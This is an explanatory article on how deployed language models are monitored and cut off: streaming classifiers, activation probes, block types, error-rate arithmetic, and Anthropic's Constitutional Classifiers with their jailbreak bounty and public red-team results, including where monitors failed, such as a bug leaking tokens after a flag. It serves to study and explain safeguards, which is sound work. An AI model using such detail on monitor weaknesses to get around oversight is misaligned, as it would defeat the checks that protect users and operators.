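# How deployed AI models are monitored, blocked and cut off while they run

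## How a running model is checked and stopped

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, run other software around the model to help enforce their rules. Some of this software reads what users send, and some reads what the model writes back. If it flags something as forbidden, the company can stop the answer, move the request to a different model, end the conversation or close the user's account. Much of this software consists of classifiers, which are models, often small ones, trained to label text, in this case as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. A monitor is any automated system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can raise a flag or trigger a block, so a classifier running on live traffic is one kind of monitor.

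Much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from system cards, which developers publish with new models to report their tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers topics including training data, the company's internal use of the model, its biological and hacking capabilities, and the safeguards against their misuse. Cards change after publication. The log at the head of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has six entries from its first four weeks, including a correction to health scores that came from a misconfigured test. The developer chooses what goes in the card. For instance, the safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes a fuller internal report and omits details that might help an attacker. OpenAI also runs many of the safety tests in its cards with the safeguards around the model switched off, so those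 scores measure the model alone and are weak evidence about the product that people use.

### One request, from prompt to later review

The first check can run before the model writes anything, when a classifier screens the complete prompt. But a prompt often doesn't show what its author wants. A question about how a toxin gets into food, for example, may come from a cook, a student or a poisoner.

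Then the model starts to write. It produces tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word, one at a time, and each depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. Further checks read this growing response. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes a fast classifier that scans every conversation for two subjects, hacking on the one hand and biology and chemistry on the other. Whatever it flags goes to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which works out where the response falls in a written list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. (Such a two-stage check is much cheaper, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, because the light classifier deals with most conversations alone.)

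A monitor can read more than the text on the screen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists conversation history, a user's past interactions, the model's internal activations and its chain of thought, which are the steps a reasoning model writes out before its answer.

Many models now also act as agents. They write tool calls, which are requests for other software to do things such as run code, open a page or send a message. An agent's actions may cause harm even without a malicious user, since the agent can go beyond what its user authorised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a system of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop it automatically. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had applied this monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools, and it says the monitoring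 takes significant computing power.

The last check comes after the exchange is over. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries to find accounts whose conduct looks harmful only in aggregate. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. Review at this stage is too late to stop an answer, but it can use context that a check on a half-finished sentence mostly lacks.

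### Why streaming forces a choice

A long answer can take a while to generate, so services stream it, sending the response piece by piece while the model is still producing it. Users can start reading sooner, but the text is harder to classify because most classifiers were trained on complete texts. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a service that checks only finished answers must either hold each one back until the check is done, or show it at once and withdraw it if it fails the check, by which time the user has read it.

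Scanning a response in smaller pieces shortens the delay, but developers must still choose between delaying text and sending it unchecked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a guide for developers on Amazon's cloud, describes this choice as a setting. In the default synchronous mode, the filter holds one or more chunks of text and scans them before releasing them, which delays every chunk slightly. In asynchronous mode, each chunk is sent immediately while the scan runs in the background. If the scan finds a problem, the filter blocks later chunks but doesn't retract those already sent. Microsoft announced a similar asynchronous filter for its Azure service, restricted it to customers approved to use modified filters, and warned that the faster mode could be less safe.

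GPT-5.6 uses a third arrangement on two of its three models, Sol and Terra. Text streams normally until classifiers that monitor the model's activations detect a pattern typical of harmful content. The system then pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. This delays only suspicious answers, but it depends on the classifiers flagging harmful content in time.

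Li and colleagues built a monitor to detect harmful responses before they are complete, because a classifier trained on whole answers does worse on fragments and tends to stop them late. They assembled about 29,000 prompts and responses with a harmfulness label on every word. They trained the monitor to score each new token and to use the label on the whole response to learn which openings tend to lead to harmful content. It came close to the accuracy of classifiers that read the whole response, after seeing on average only the first 18% of the tokens. Harmful responses in their data are about 415 words long, so 18% is around 75 words. Harmful words are spread fairly evenly through these responses, so a reader in asynchronous mode would already have seen some of the harmful material. The word labels are also rough, because the researchers had a language model mark harmful sentences and then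 counted every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that estimates how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished response would be, rather than looking for the exact point at which the text turns harmful. It learned to do this from examples in which a model had completed the same opening many times. On F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a monitor misses harm or flags harmless text, the guard scored 81.9 on streaming responses, against 80.4 for an earlier streaming guard of the same size. It scored 88.2 on prompts. The six-point gap suggests that unfinished responses are harder to judge than prompts, as one would expect, but the evidence is weak because the benchmarks differ.

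Li and colleagues leave part of the trade-off to the operator, who sets how many suspect tokens must accumulate before the monitor ends the response. With a lower threshold, the monitor misses fewer harmful answers but interrupts more harmless ones.

### What can happen after a flag

A block is an intervention by a system outside the model that prevents or cuts off a response. Companies have several other measures besides. In rough order of severity:

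1. Block before any output: the user gets a notice or an error in place of an answer.
2. Cut-off midway: the text stops, and the part already sent remains.
3. Withdrawal of displayed text: the interface removes words that the user has already seen.
4. Fallback: the system passes the flagged request to a less capable model, which answers it.
5. Locked conversation: the user cannot continue this exchange but can open another.
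6. Suspended account: the user loses the service, for a time or for good.
7. Terminated agent run: the system halts a model partway through a task, and whatever the agent has already changed stays changed.

The order is based on how far a measure reaches beyond one answer, and it is easy to dispute. Many users would prefer a fallback to a block, since they at least get a reply. Halting an agent may be trivial, or it may leave a company's files half converted. OpenAI makes halts less disruptive for Astra where it can. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, the system may pause the task and ask the user to review the action. For developers who use the model through the programming interface (API), the task stops.

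The categories also overlap in practice, since cutting off a response can in effect lock the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, warns that after a classifier cuts off a response, attempts to continue will keep failing until the developer removes or rewords the turn that triggered it, or clears the history. Some measures are milder than any on the list. When a classifier flags a request as likely to be for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the text the model receives to steer the answer without stopping it. At the other extreme, the Frontier Model Forum mentions referring severe cases to law enforcement.

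### Refusals, and answers that hold something back

All of these act on the model from outside. In a refusal, the model itself writes that it will not help, because its developer trained it to do so. Users cannot always tell a refusal from a block, and API labels can add to the confusion. Anthropic's API uses the label "refusal" when a classifier stops a response, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text without a label, so a count of these labels includes the classifier's blocks but not the model's own refusals.

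A model's refusals and a separate classifier can fail independently. A user who persuades the model to answer must still get the answer past the classifier, which was not part of the conversation. OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the model so that the classifiers' errors coincide with the model's less often.

OpenAI has also moved its models away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with two requests to o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but declined the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Refusal training had taught it to judge the intent behind a question rather than the danger of the answer.

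Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general one without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, each reply earns a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *s* is safety and *h* is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Because the two multiply, neither can make up for the absence of the other. Take some invented scores for a dangerous question. A complete answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, say *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and earns 0.1. A general overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative, which is why even a refusal can score well if it is a good one.

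On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points where the intent was ambiguous and by 10 where it was malicious. Because the two models differ in many other ways, Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of models that differed only in their safety training, one for safe completion and one for refusal. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. Automatic grading found the safe-completion model slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The matched comparison is therefore mainly evidence that safe-completion training makes answers more helpful at about the same level of safety. GPT-5's failures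 were also less severe than o3's on 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 14.7% of its unsafe answers were rated as moderate or high harm, against 42.7% of o3's.

For anyone watching from outside, this makes the model's own restraint harder to see. A partial answer looks like an answer.

### How often a monitor is wrong

Three measures describe a monitor's errors. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. The last two are easy to confuse, but because harmful exchanges are rare, a monitor with a low false positive rate can still have low precision.

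Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 50,000 | about 9,949,900 | 9,999,900 |

The monitor catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges. It also flags 0.5% of the nearly 10 million harmless ones, or about 50,000. Its precision is therefore about 0.19%, which means about one flag in 500 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

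A monitor's precision depends on the traffic as much as on the monitor. In the dataset of Li and colleagues, where 44% of the responses are harmful, this monitor would have a precision above 99% with the same recall and false positive rate. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in live use. The rate of harmful responses in real traffic varies by subject. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the final turn, and estimated that 8.6 turns in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. At that rate, about one in 62 of the example monitor's flags would be correct. The most serious kinds of misuse are presumably far rarer.

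Recall is hard to measure because nobody sees the harmful cases a monitor misses. A developer can measure it only on harmful examples it has collected, and the result depends on which ones. OpenAI reports recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for hacking for its GPT-5.6 monitors, based on a deliberately difficult set of borderline, synthetic and investigated cases. The table gives no false positive rate, though that rate is easier to estimate in live use. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is almost the same as the share of all traffic that the monitor flags.

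If a company automatically blocks all 50,000 flagged exchanges, it interrupts about 526 harmless ones for each harmful one it stops. That may be reasonable when the harmful exchange could help somebody make a biological weapon, and absurd when it is merely rude. It also depends on the intervention. Switching to a weaker model does little harm to an innocent user, so it can be acceptable even when nearly all the flags are wrong. Closing an account does more harm and requires a more accurate monitor.

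Sending every flag to a person is impractical. At two minutes each, reviewing 50,000 flags to find 95 harmful exchanges would take one person about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, and no reviewer can judge an answer while it is streaming. The Frontier Model Forum says people may be better at ambiguous cases but are slow and hard to scale, and that letting staff read users' conversations reduces privacy. The sensible division is for software to stop individual answers, where speed matters and mistakes are easy to undo, and for people to make decisions about accounts after the flags have been filtered.

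Counting repeated flags on one account picks out specialists along with attackers, because false alarms don't fall at random. A microbiologist whose legitimate question trips the biology monitor on Monday will probably trip it again on Tuesday with a similar one. OpenAI concedes that enforcement against accounts is "a coarse tool" for this problem. Its remedy is trusted access, a programme that relaxes some of the blocks for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

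## Anthropic's first streaming classifiers, 2025

In January 2025, a team at Anthropic published the design of a system that can stop a response mid-sentence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses, trained from the same written policy. Anthropic put a version into service that May. It has published a good deal about how the system works and where it fails, but many of the numbers come from versions earlier than the one customers received.

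The system is meant to stop bypasses, often called jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a guarded model to provide what its safeguards should withhold. The team was mainly concerned with universal bypasses, meaning a single strategy that draws detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and that a person without training can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Such a person would need reliable help repeatedly, so an occasional lucky answer would be of little use. Most of the headline results depend on this argument, because they count only universal bypasses as successful attacks.

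### From a written policy to training data

Building the classifiers starts with a constitution, a list in plain English of what they should and shouldn't block. The published example concerns chemical weapons. Its harmful side covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around export controls. Its harmless side is much longer and includes the chemistry of fireworks, water purification and making a sandwich. It also includes creating a fake ID and planning an assassination, because the classifiers in this example target only chemical weapons. Refusing those other requests is left to the model's own training.

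Adding training data generated from the harmless list also improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the classifiers learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text more precisely. If innocent text gets lower scores, the operators can also set a lower threshold for blocking and catch more attacks.

A version of Claude without safety training then writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any answers that are refusals. In the next step, augmentation, software makes many variants of each example without changing its meaning or label. It translates and paraphrases the text, and rewrites some of it in the style of known bypasses, so that the classifiers learn to recognise more than plain requests in English. The team also added harmless prompts from contractors,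 and used no customer conversations for this.

If a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new data, which is far quicker than collecting real examples. The drawback is that the classifiers learn the policy indirectly, from whatever examples another model produced for each category.

### How a partial response gets a score

Both classifiers are language models with further training. The prompt classifier receives the whole prompt in a template with a question about whether the prompt is harmful, and answers by predicting the next words. The response classifier has an extra layer, called a value head, that turns its internal state after each token into a number between 0 and 1. It keeps its earlier calculations, so each new token needs only one more step. The team found that predicting words was more accurate for both classifiers, but chose the value head for responses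 because it made streaming simpler.

For a response of *T* tokens, training minimises the quantity

*L* = *λN* + Σ ℓ(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, 2, …, *T*

Here *y* is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and *p*ₜ is the score after *t* tokens. The penalty ℓ is −ln *p*ₜ for a harmful response and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, so it grows as the score moves away from *y*. *N*, weighted by *λ*, is the ordinary error in predicting the next token. Including it maintains the classifier's ability to model language.

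The label *y* is the same at every token. The first five words of a harmful answer therefore count as harmful, even if they are only a polite introduction. For a single example this makes little sense, but it works over many. Suppose an opening occurs in 100 training responses, of which 30 turn out to be harmful. The average penalty for giving that opening a score of *p* is

−0.3 ln *p* − 0.7 ln(1 − *p*)

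which is lowest at *p* = 0.3. Training therefore pushes each score towards the probability that a response with this beginning will turn out to be harmful. The score can rise before the dangerous part arrives, and nobody has to mark the individual harmful words, as Li and colleagues did for their monitor.

There is one complication. Once the system has stopped a response, it can't take the decision back, so a single high score matters more than the low ones around it. To reflect this, the team gradually replaced each score in training with the highest score so far:

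*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*) *s*ₜ + *ω* max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the raw score from the value head. The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then receives any correction.

### From a score to a halt

In service, the system compares each score with a fixed threshold and stops the response when a score exceeds it. Take an invented response and a threshold of 0.6:

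| Token | Score | Highest score so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | sent |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | sent |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | sent |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.11 | sent |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | sent |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.34 | sent |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 | stream stops |

The user sees six tokens. A threshold of 0.3 would have stopped the stream at the fifth, but it would also have cut off every harmless response whose score ever went above 0.3.

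Using the maximum affects training but doesn't change where this response stops, because the maximum first exceeds 0.6 at the same token as the score does. If the response was harmless, the score of 0.71 produces a loss of −ln(0.29), or about 1.24, at that token. With the maximum, the loss is at least that high at every later token too, however low the later scores are. In a response of several hundred tokens, one false spike therefore adds a large total loss, so training strongly pushes the classifier to avoid such spikes.

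Each classifier has its own threshold. The team tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. The limit was 5% for single questions from WildChat and for harmless prompts that sound risky. The low false positive rate on ordinary conversation therefore partly reflects a limit the team set in advance, and recall is the share of attacks the classifiers could catch within these limits.

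### Thousands of hours of attacks on a prototype

The team first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a policy covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, and estimates that 183 were active. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a bypass that worked on all of them. An automatic grader compared each answer with those of an unrestricted model, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well. The team estimates from usage logs and participants' own reports that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

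None of the 113 reports that participants submitted passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the team required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six with all their reports combined.

One report at first seemed to answer everything because a bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the response classifier had flagged the text. Stopping a response depends on the server as much as on the classifier, so a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

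The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Attacks are much easier to withstand when a system refuses that many requests, so the result is evidence that the approach can work, but only weak evidence that it would work in a version people would want to use.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed by the focus on universal bypasses, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in defence of their choice. Imagine a weapon that takes 50 steps, where an unrestricted model gives a novice a 95% chance of success at each. Based on their best participant, they assume that the guarded model gives a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, and that a partial answer works half the time. The chance of success at each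 step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰).

In this calculation, the novice gets only one try at each step. Sharma and colleagues accept that people working on real projects can recover from failures, since someone who notices a failure can ask again and lose only some time. The argument is also of little help against someone who already knows most of the process and needs only two or three answers, so Willison's objection is right about such a person.

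The team also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to see how much each part of the system reduced successful attacks. With only the model's safety training, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the response classifier cut it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction on this sample came from blocking prompts before the model wrote anything, though the response classifier might have caught many of the same attacks by itself.

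### The automated test and its costs

For a more practical version, the team trained the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, expanded the harmless list and limited the policy to chemical weapons. They then generated attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions and kept only those that could get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the paper, reports that 86% of 10,000 such prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

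The 86% is high partly because many of the chosen attacks were among the most effective against current models. In the replayed sample, which used a different grading standard, the figure was 14%. The fall is still impressive, and the test included kinds of attack that weren't in the classifiers' training data. But a person whose attack is blocked will try something else, which the generated attacks didn't do.

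The main test also judged complete responses. To see what a user would have read before the halt, the team took each response that the response classifier had blocked and cut it off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model judged these fragments and found harmful ones in 117 of 10,000 attempts, or 1.17%. The system failed to block another 3.3% of attempts, so up to about 4.5% could have given the attacker something useful. By that model's judgments, late halts were a minority of the failures.

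On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, counting blocks as refusals. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. But classifiers of this kind can only add blocks, so a larger sample is needed to measure the increase, and this result doesn't suggest that it is zero. At the same rate, a million conversations would include 3,800 extra refusals, presumably almost all of them mistakes.

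The classifiers also increased computing by an estimated 23.7%. The team calculated this from API prices and average prompt and response lengths, assuming an efficient setup that checks whole responses. The average prompt in their sample, including any earlier conversation and documents, had about 19,300 tokens, and the average response about 600. Prompts therefore make up roughly 97% of the text that the classifiers process. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and its technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describe a design that needs less computing and starts with a check on the model's internal activations.

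### Why chemists fare worse than the average

The figure of 0.38 points is an average, and the effect differs greatly between users. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which has graduate-level questions that are hard to answer by searching the web.

The average rate of wrongful blocks can be low even if the system often blocks chemists, because few people ask about advanced chemistry. Suppose that advanced chemistry makes up 0.5% of conversations, and that the system wrongly blocks 26% of those and 0.25% of all others. The average would be about 0.38%, the same as the published figure. If the rate for advanced chemistry then doubled, the average would rise by only 0.13 points. That is six or seven more blocked conversations in a sample of 5,000, which would be hard to tell from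 chance.

Exam questions may also differ from what chemists ask in their work. The team therefore picked out 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That 3.4% is nine times the average increase but far below the GPQA figure, probably because most people who ask ChatGPT about chemistry aren't researchers.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the false positives to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness. But larger classifiers also need more computing, and the team had just switched to a smaller model to reduce it. The company therefore has to either use more computing or wrongly block more questions from chemists.

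### The public test of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic later added prizes. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal bypass, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

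The figure of 339 includes only people who got past the first question, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), so many more may have tried and failed. The four who finished took at least 33 hours each, and 50 hours on average.

Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could retrain them in deployment. But the test was short, and a determined group could spend far longer than 50 hours on an attack.

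The answers that got through were also mostly less complete than those of an unrestricted model, and scored lower on average on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that bypasses make the model less useful. The evidence is weak, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it.

### Into service with Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers switched on. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Its ASL-3 level applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed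 this level, but couldn't rule it out and applied it as a precaution. In a review of the policy the following February, Anthropic (2026) judged that the safeguards had been feasible at reasonable cost, but still found the capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were not meant to stop bypasses that aren't universal, misuse unrelated to these weapons, or requests for single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. According to a footnote in the activation report, the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the automated test and the public test had both been about chemical weapons.

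Anthropic therefore ran new tests before the release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attacks based on 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of effective attacks from the earlier rewards programme, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology, they blocked 72.3%, which Anthropic reports as evidence of broad coverage. However, the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information, so this result also suggests a high false positive rate for virologists doing ordinary work.

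The system card shows how the safeguards affected only one side of this trade-off. Anthropic reports that they blocked every harmful biology response when it repeated its test of forbidden requests. The share of harmless responses across all subjects rose only from 98.43% to 98.76%, as expected, since the classifiers cover just one subject. The card says Opus 4 refused 0.07% of permitted requests on sensitive subjects, but doesn't give the rate with the safeguards on.

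Researchers whose work would trigger the classifiers can get an exemption. Anthropic grants these to organisations it already has a relationship with, after checking that they are legitimate and reasonably secure and have followed its rules in the past. An exemption switches off only certain blocks. Anthropic continues to monitor the organisation's use and can switch the blocks back on. The exemptions help established laboratories more than students or independent researchers, whose questions may be equally innocent.

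### What Anthropic said it could not show

The activation report says that the company is "not declaring that we have achieved total assurance", and the accompanying safeguards report explains why. Anthropic couldn't set a numerical target for robustness because nobody can yet measure how likely AI is to help someone make such a weapon. It instead adopted a qualitative standard of putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met this kind of standard.

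The results from the large human tests also might not carry over to the classifiers in service. These were smaller than the ones in the public test and had a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. Anthropic was also less confident about stopping attackers who need only a little guidance, a concern close to Willison's point about partial bypasses.

Anthropic forecast that effective, publicly known universal bypasses would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. Its case for safety therefore depends heavily on finding bypasses and repairing the classifiers quickly. In a trial of this process, the company generated variations on known attacks and retrained a classifier on them in 30 to 40 minutes, though putting a new classifier into service could take days. The success rate of later attacks from the same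 programme fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on GPQA biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Another trial tested whether a known bypass would help a novice. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had an unrestricted model, and eight had a guarded model and a working bypass. The bypass group did no better than the internet-only group, while the group with the unrestricted model did significantly better. The result supports the idea that bypasses damage the model's answers, but the groups were small and the trial used only one bypass. Anthropic warns against assuming that other bypasses would have the same effect.

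When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic said it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers, and by half since Opus 4. It didn't say which rate it started from. A tenth of the 0.38-point increase would be negligible, but a tenth of the prototype's 44% would still be a serious nuisance. To make the remaining mistakes less disruptive, Anthropic also let users continue an interrupted conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, which it considered less risky for weapons of this kind.

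## Cheaper checks that read the model's internal state

The classifiers that Anthropic put into service in 2025 are separate language models that read every token of a conversation. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, whatever the conversation is about. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a monitor as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of the service.

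A probe avoids most of this computation. It is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates for each token on the way to choosing the next one. The model calculates them anyway, so the probe only has to multiply them by weights and add up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives figures for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the 4-billion-parameter classifier.

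A probe needs access to the model's activations, so a company can use one on a model it runs itself, but a customer who reaches the model through an API can't. Each probe is also trained on a particular model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe.

### A score for every partial response

The simplest version is a linear head. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, write it as

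*p*ₜ = softmax(*W* *h*ₜ + *b*)

Here *h*ₜ is the hidden state at token *t*, a list of *d* activations from one layer once the model has read that far. *W* is a table of learned weights with *d* columns and two rows, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and *b* is a pair of learned constants. *W* and *b* turn the hidden state into two raw scores, called logits. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives two probabilities that add up to 1. If the logits are 1.5 for safe and −0.5 for unsafe, the probability of "unsafe" is about 12%. In HaloGuard 2.0, *d* is 1,024, so the head has 2,050 learned numbers in total.

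With two labels, only the difference between the logits matters, and one row of weights is enough to compute it. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a single row, and its *h*ₜ concatenates the activations from all the layers.

Most language models are causal, meaning the calculation for each token uses only that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at token 40 is therefore the same whether the response stops there or continues. One pass over a 500-token response produces 500 scores, and the fortieth is the same score the first 40 tokens would have received by themselves. As the model writes, each new token adds one score without changing the earlier ones.

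A classifier that reads a whole text and then writes a verdict must reread the text whenever it grows. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) simulated this by resubmitting the response after every 32 tokens. At that rate, checking a 512-token response takes 16 passes and processes 4,352 tokens, 8.5 times the length of the response. The report found that the computation needed by Qwen's own token-by-token guard grew almost in proportion to the length, while the computation needed for resubmission grew much faster.

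### Keeping one odd token from stopping an answer

A guard that scores every token can make an error at any token. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if a streaming guard triggers on it at any point, and blocking in deployment works the same way. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in 100,000, and its errors were independent, it would stop about 1% of harmless 1,000-token responses. Real errors tend to cluster, but the problem remains, and operators deal with it by combining the scores of neighbouring tokens.

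Averaging over the whole text is the obvious method, and it works badly on long inputs because a short harmful passage hardly moves the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a probe of this kind did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. They got much better results from an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight:

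*m*ₜ = 0.5 *s*ₜ + 0.5 *m*ₜ₋₁

where *s*ₜ is the score for token *t* and *m*₀ is 0. The text's overall score is the highest value that *m*ₜ reaches. Take two invented responses and a threshold of 0.6:

| Token | Single spike: score | Moving average | Sustained rise: score | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
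| 4 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

The single spike never reaches the threshold, while the sustained rise crosses it at the second high score. Smoothing delays the crossing by one token here, and heavier smoothing would delay it further. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averaged logits over a sliding window during training and found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best. The deployed system uses a moving average, which only needs to store one number between tokens.

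The same team also changed how the errors count in training. As in 2025, each example has a single label, but the penalty at each position now has the weight

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ), summed over all positions *k*

where *z*ₜ is the smoothed logit. Suppose that a harmful response has logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The third gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe pays almost nothing for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless response with the same logits, the third position again gets nearly all the weight, and this time it is a confident mistake with a heavy penalty. That suits streaming, where one false flag ends the answer. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks on a fixed test set, and the two together did best.

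A rule that smooths too much, waiting for a long run of high scores, can't stop a harmful answer of three words. Lenin and colleagues point out that this failure has little effect on benchmark averages because such short answers are rare in the test sets. Their English guard therefore stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70.

### Two checks in a row

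A probe uses little enough compute to run on all traffic, but it makes more mistakes than a good language model. The usual solution is a two-stage check, in which the probe screens all traffic and a classifier that uses more compute checks only what the probe flags.

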